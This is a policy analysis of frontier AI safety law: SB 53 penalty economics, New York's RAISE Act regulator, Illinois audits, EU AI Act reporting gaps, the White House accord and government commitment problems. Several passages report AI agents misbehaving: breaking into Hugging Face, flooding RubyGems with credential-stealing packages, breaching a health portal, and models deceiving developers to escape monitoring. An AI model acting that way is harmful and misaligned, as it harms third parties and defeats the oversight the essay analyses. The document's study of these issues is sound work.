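The developer can still rewrite its framework. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. The law doesn't require advance notice. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. On that schedule, a developer could loosen its framework on the first day, release the model under the looser rule, and publish the change three days after the release. But it would have to publish summaries of its risk assessments with the model, so outsiders might notice that they didn't match the published framework.

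Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. A penalty deters a breach only if its size times the chance of having to pay it exceeds what the developer gains from the breach. Even if detection is certain, a $1 million penalty can't deter a breach worth more than that to the developer. If the attorney general catches one breach in ten, the penalty deters only breaches worth less than $100,000.

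The maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, is about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company that the law fully covers. If following its framework caused a six-week delay that cost such a company a tenth of its revenue over that time, ignoring the framework would save it about $5.8 million. The attorney general could allege several violations, but the law doesn't say how to count them. If each of the three OpenAI releases that the Midas Project complained about counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

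A breach could also lose a developer the public's trust, which, as in the earlier reputation example, could hurt it far more than a fine. A court judgment would be much harder to explain away than a rumor. Customers or investors might also sue, although they would have to rely on other laws. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

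SB 53 may therefore do more good by exposing breaches than by fining developers for them. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a substantial danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain managers. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their being punished, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

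In the earlier example, each of 60 insiders had a one-in-1,000 chance of speaking out, which gave a detection rate of 5.8 percent. If legal protection raised each person's chance to one in 200, the rate would be 26 percent, enough to protect the promise even in the reversed case, which needs 19 percent. But these employees would report to officials, not to the public, and their reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the developer's reputation would suffer only if the attorney general acted or somebody leaked the report.

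The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception sensibly protects honest mistakes, but the attorney general may therefore need to show what the developer knew when it made the statement. Internal records and employees' testimony would then be very important.

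### New York's regulator and Illinois's auditors

New York rewrote its RAISE Act to give it the same basic design as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). At the end of 2026, developers can register but don't have to comply until the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

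The biggest difference is that New York has a regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services, that will monitor compliance and can write further rules. DWT notes that California's agency can't write such rules. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. Both states require developers to send regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. In New York, the office must agree to any schedule less frequent than every three months, whereas in California developers can set their own reasonable schedule.

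The text published by the New York State Senate requires large developers to fund the office in proportionate shares. This resembles Gujarat's central fund for auditors in that a developer can't withhold payment from an office that displeases it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, which is little for companies of this size. Private parties can't sue under the act.

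The office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). It is too early to judge whether the office or the unit will have enough technical staff to question a developer's account of its own model.

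As introduced, the RAISE Act would also have required large developers to retain outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, according to Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, and it takes effect in 2027. An annual audit could catch a developer that ignores its framework. Neither California nor New York provides for routine checks of whether developers follow theirs. How much an audit catches will depend on who selects the auditor and what the auditor can see.

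All of these laws could be short-lived. DWT reports that President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT considers the New York and California laws prime targets. A developer that expects a court or Congress to strike down a law has less reason to build its procedures around it.

### Larger fines in Europe, and a gap in what developers must report

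The European Union's AI Act has much larger penalties than California's law. It places special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and only the European Commission enforces them. The act as adopted in 2024 allowed the Commission to use its powers over these developers from 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model, with or without independent experts, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3 percent is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

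Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which OpenAI and others have signed. The code is voluntary, but the Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow it and that they can expect "increased trust", according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The code also names dangers that developers must address, including all four in OpenAI's framework for California, so the European list may have influenced OpenAI's legal obligations there.

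The code as published in July 2025 also calls for independent outside evaluation. It makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that searches for a qualified evaluator but can't find one. Few organizations can do this work, so the second exception could apply often.

The Commission's powers are of little use if it doesn't hear about a problem. Developers must report "serious incidents", but the act's definition was written for finished AI systems rather than the models inside them. It covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI explains that "property" seems to mean physical objects, so a developer may not have to report an AI agent breaking into another company's computers. The Commission's guidelines and the code extend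 the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding. It is also unclear how far the act applies to a model that a company uses only internally.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the Commission's AI Office. It didn't report an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It also hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. A company that wanted to conceal an incident could also cite that uncertainty as an innocent explanation.

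California's definition has similar gaps. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the developer has to judge. When an incident qualifies, the developer has to submit little more than the date, the reason it qualifies and a short description. The state's emergency office receives these reports, but SB 53 doesn't authorize it to demand a technical investigation.

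A developer can also limit what the state learns from the summaries of internal risk by making fewer or less thorough assessments, because it has to summarize only the assessments it makes. Polinsky and Shavell found the same problem with rules that require disclosure but not testing. Executive Order N-9-26 has asked California officials to recommend changes to the law, including a broader definition of incidents. LawAI proposes that developers report observable events, such as a model getting around its controls, whether or not anyone is harmed, and that the state be able to compel records and testimony. Both proposals would leave less to the developer's judgment.

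### Six companies' deadlines

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies agreed to four commitments at the White House: internal controls on their models, an internal team to monitor them, independent audits, and oversight by a board committee. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the administration announced no way to enforce it, Duball reported.

The accord originally had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to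 hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These dates make the accord more credible, because anyone can see whether a company has named an auditor by New Year's Day. But the companies haven't set a date for the auditors to finish, and each company writes the minimum standards it will later be judged against. A company could meet every deadline with a narrow audit and low standards. The commitment on board meetings is weaker still, because the companies only say they aim to hold one, so a company that doesn't hold one hasn't broken its word.

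There are reasons to start this way. Trump argued that frontier models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to get into them, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start. An auditor that begins work in January could gain experience needed for a later law. The accord contains no penalties, but the companies may not feel entirely free to ignore it, because the administration that negotiated it has other ways to punish them.

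### Strong sanctions and few published rules

Earlier in 2026, the administration showed that it could restrict the release of AI models. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it didn't create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

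This design is almost the opposite of California's. Access before release lets officials look for danger before anyone depends on the model. A forced withdrawal costs a developer more when the model is more valuable, so the government doesn't have to guess how large a fine would need to be.

Even so, a developer may still release a dangerous model despite the threat of withdrawal. In the reversed case, suppose the government forces 70 percent of dangerous models off the market before they earn anything. The developer still expects 0.3 × 14 = 4.2 from releasing one and 0 from holding it. To deter the release, each withdrawal would have to cost the developer at least 6 on top of the lost earnings, for example in wasted spending or lost customers.

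Withdrawals, like an auditor's penalties, also have to affect dangerous models more often than safe ones. Without published rules, a developer can't predict which releases will lead to a withdrawal, and the public can't tell whether the government acted because of the risk.

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department illustrates the second problem. The company refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the department declared it a supply chain risk, removed its products from department systems, and barred contractors from using Claude in department-related work. An appeals court upheld the exclusion, although the majority said it had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble. In a separate case, a judge concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. Anthropic has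 asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost.

Anthropic accepts that the department may choose another supplier, but it objects to the supply chain label, which it associates with malicious actors. The dispute was about restrictions the company had publicly explained on how a customer could use the models, not about a hidden risk. Still, it shows that a developer may be punished for keeping to a published limit as well as for breaking one.

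### A government that may relent or overreach

Governments also have a commitment problem, because after learning about a risk they may no longer want to do what they promised. Suppose officials discover that a model already in wide use is dangerous. Leaving it on sale would do 60 units of harm to the public, but switching it off would do 70 because so many businesses depend on it. The government will be tempted to leave it on sale, whatever it said before. A developer that expects this has a reason to get its model into wide use quickly.

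A government can fine a developer more easily than it can make the developer withdraw a model, because a fine lets users keep the model. But it may still waive a fine that would bankrupt a company it relies on or help a foreign competitor. A central bank faces a similar temptation to break its promise of low inflation.

A government can also do more than it promised. This discretion makes it look tough, but it also makes honest reporting much more expensive for the developer. Suppose the law requires a developer to report high risk, and the only consequence of reporting is that it must hold the model, which costs it 4. If the government catches half of the developers that hide the risk, a penalty of 8 is enough to make them report it. If there is also a one-in-four chance that officials will react to the report by withdrawing another product, worth 40 to the developer, reporting costs it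 4 + 10 = 14 on average. The penalty for hiding the risk must then be at least 28.

The developer can protect itself without lying by defining incidents narrowly, running fewer tests or putting less in writing. It also has to consider who else might see its reports. California may pass incident reports to the federal government, New York's office may share them with other government bodies, and the EU's rules allow its regulators to share information with their US counterparts. A company willing to be candid with California may therefore hesitate because of what the federal government could do with the report.

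One remedy is to promise leniency to those who report incidents. Under the EU code, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI discusses going further with a safe harbor like the one in aviation, where those who report are protected from sanctions. But if the protection covered everything a developer reported, the developer could release a model it knew was dangerous, report the consequences and escape punishment. A safe harbor would work better for accidents than for deliberate breaches, but telling them apart again requires evidence of what the developer knew.

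Published limits on the government's powers would also help. A rule could state which findings allow officials to delay a release, for how long, and who hears an appeal, but it would make it harder for officials to respond to a danger nobody had foreseen. New York has chosen flexibility, and Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". That flexibility may prove useful, but a developer deciding today how much to test and record can't know what the office will demand.

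### Should developers write the rules?

Developers know more about their models than legislators do, and they can revise a framework faster than a legislature can amend a law. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said changes in technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles and proposals in an earlier House report on AI. A developer can also promise more than a divided legislature would require, and a law like SB 53 makes the stricter promise enforceable.

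SB 53 set out to implement the recommendations of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). The report proposed a "trust but verify" approach that would use the industry's expertise while having others independently verify its safety claims. The law relies much more on trust than on verification. It requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require them to involve any.

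The main argument against letting developers write their own rules is that it rewards vagueness. OpenAI is accused of violating SB 53 partly because its framework promised specific risk tiers. The law punishes developers for breaking promises but not for making weak ones, so a cautious lawyer will advise a company to promise less. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, which may help a little, depending on how strictly its regulator interprets those words.

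A developer may also know what it has built when it writes the rule, and neither state stops it from using that knowledge to choose thresholds that its next model will pass.

Governments could leave the technical details to developers but take over the parts where the conflict of interest is greatest. They could list the dangers to test for, as the EU code does, set minimum safeguards, and send in auditors the developer doesn't choose. A much smaller step would be to amend existing laws so that a developer must publish any loosening of its framework 30 days before releasing a model that depends on it, instead of up to 30 days after the loosening.
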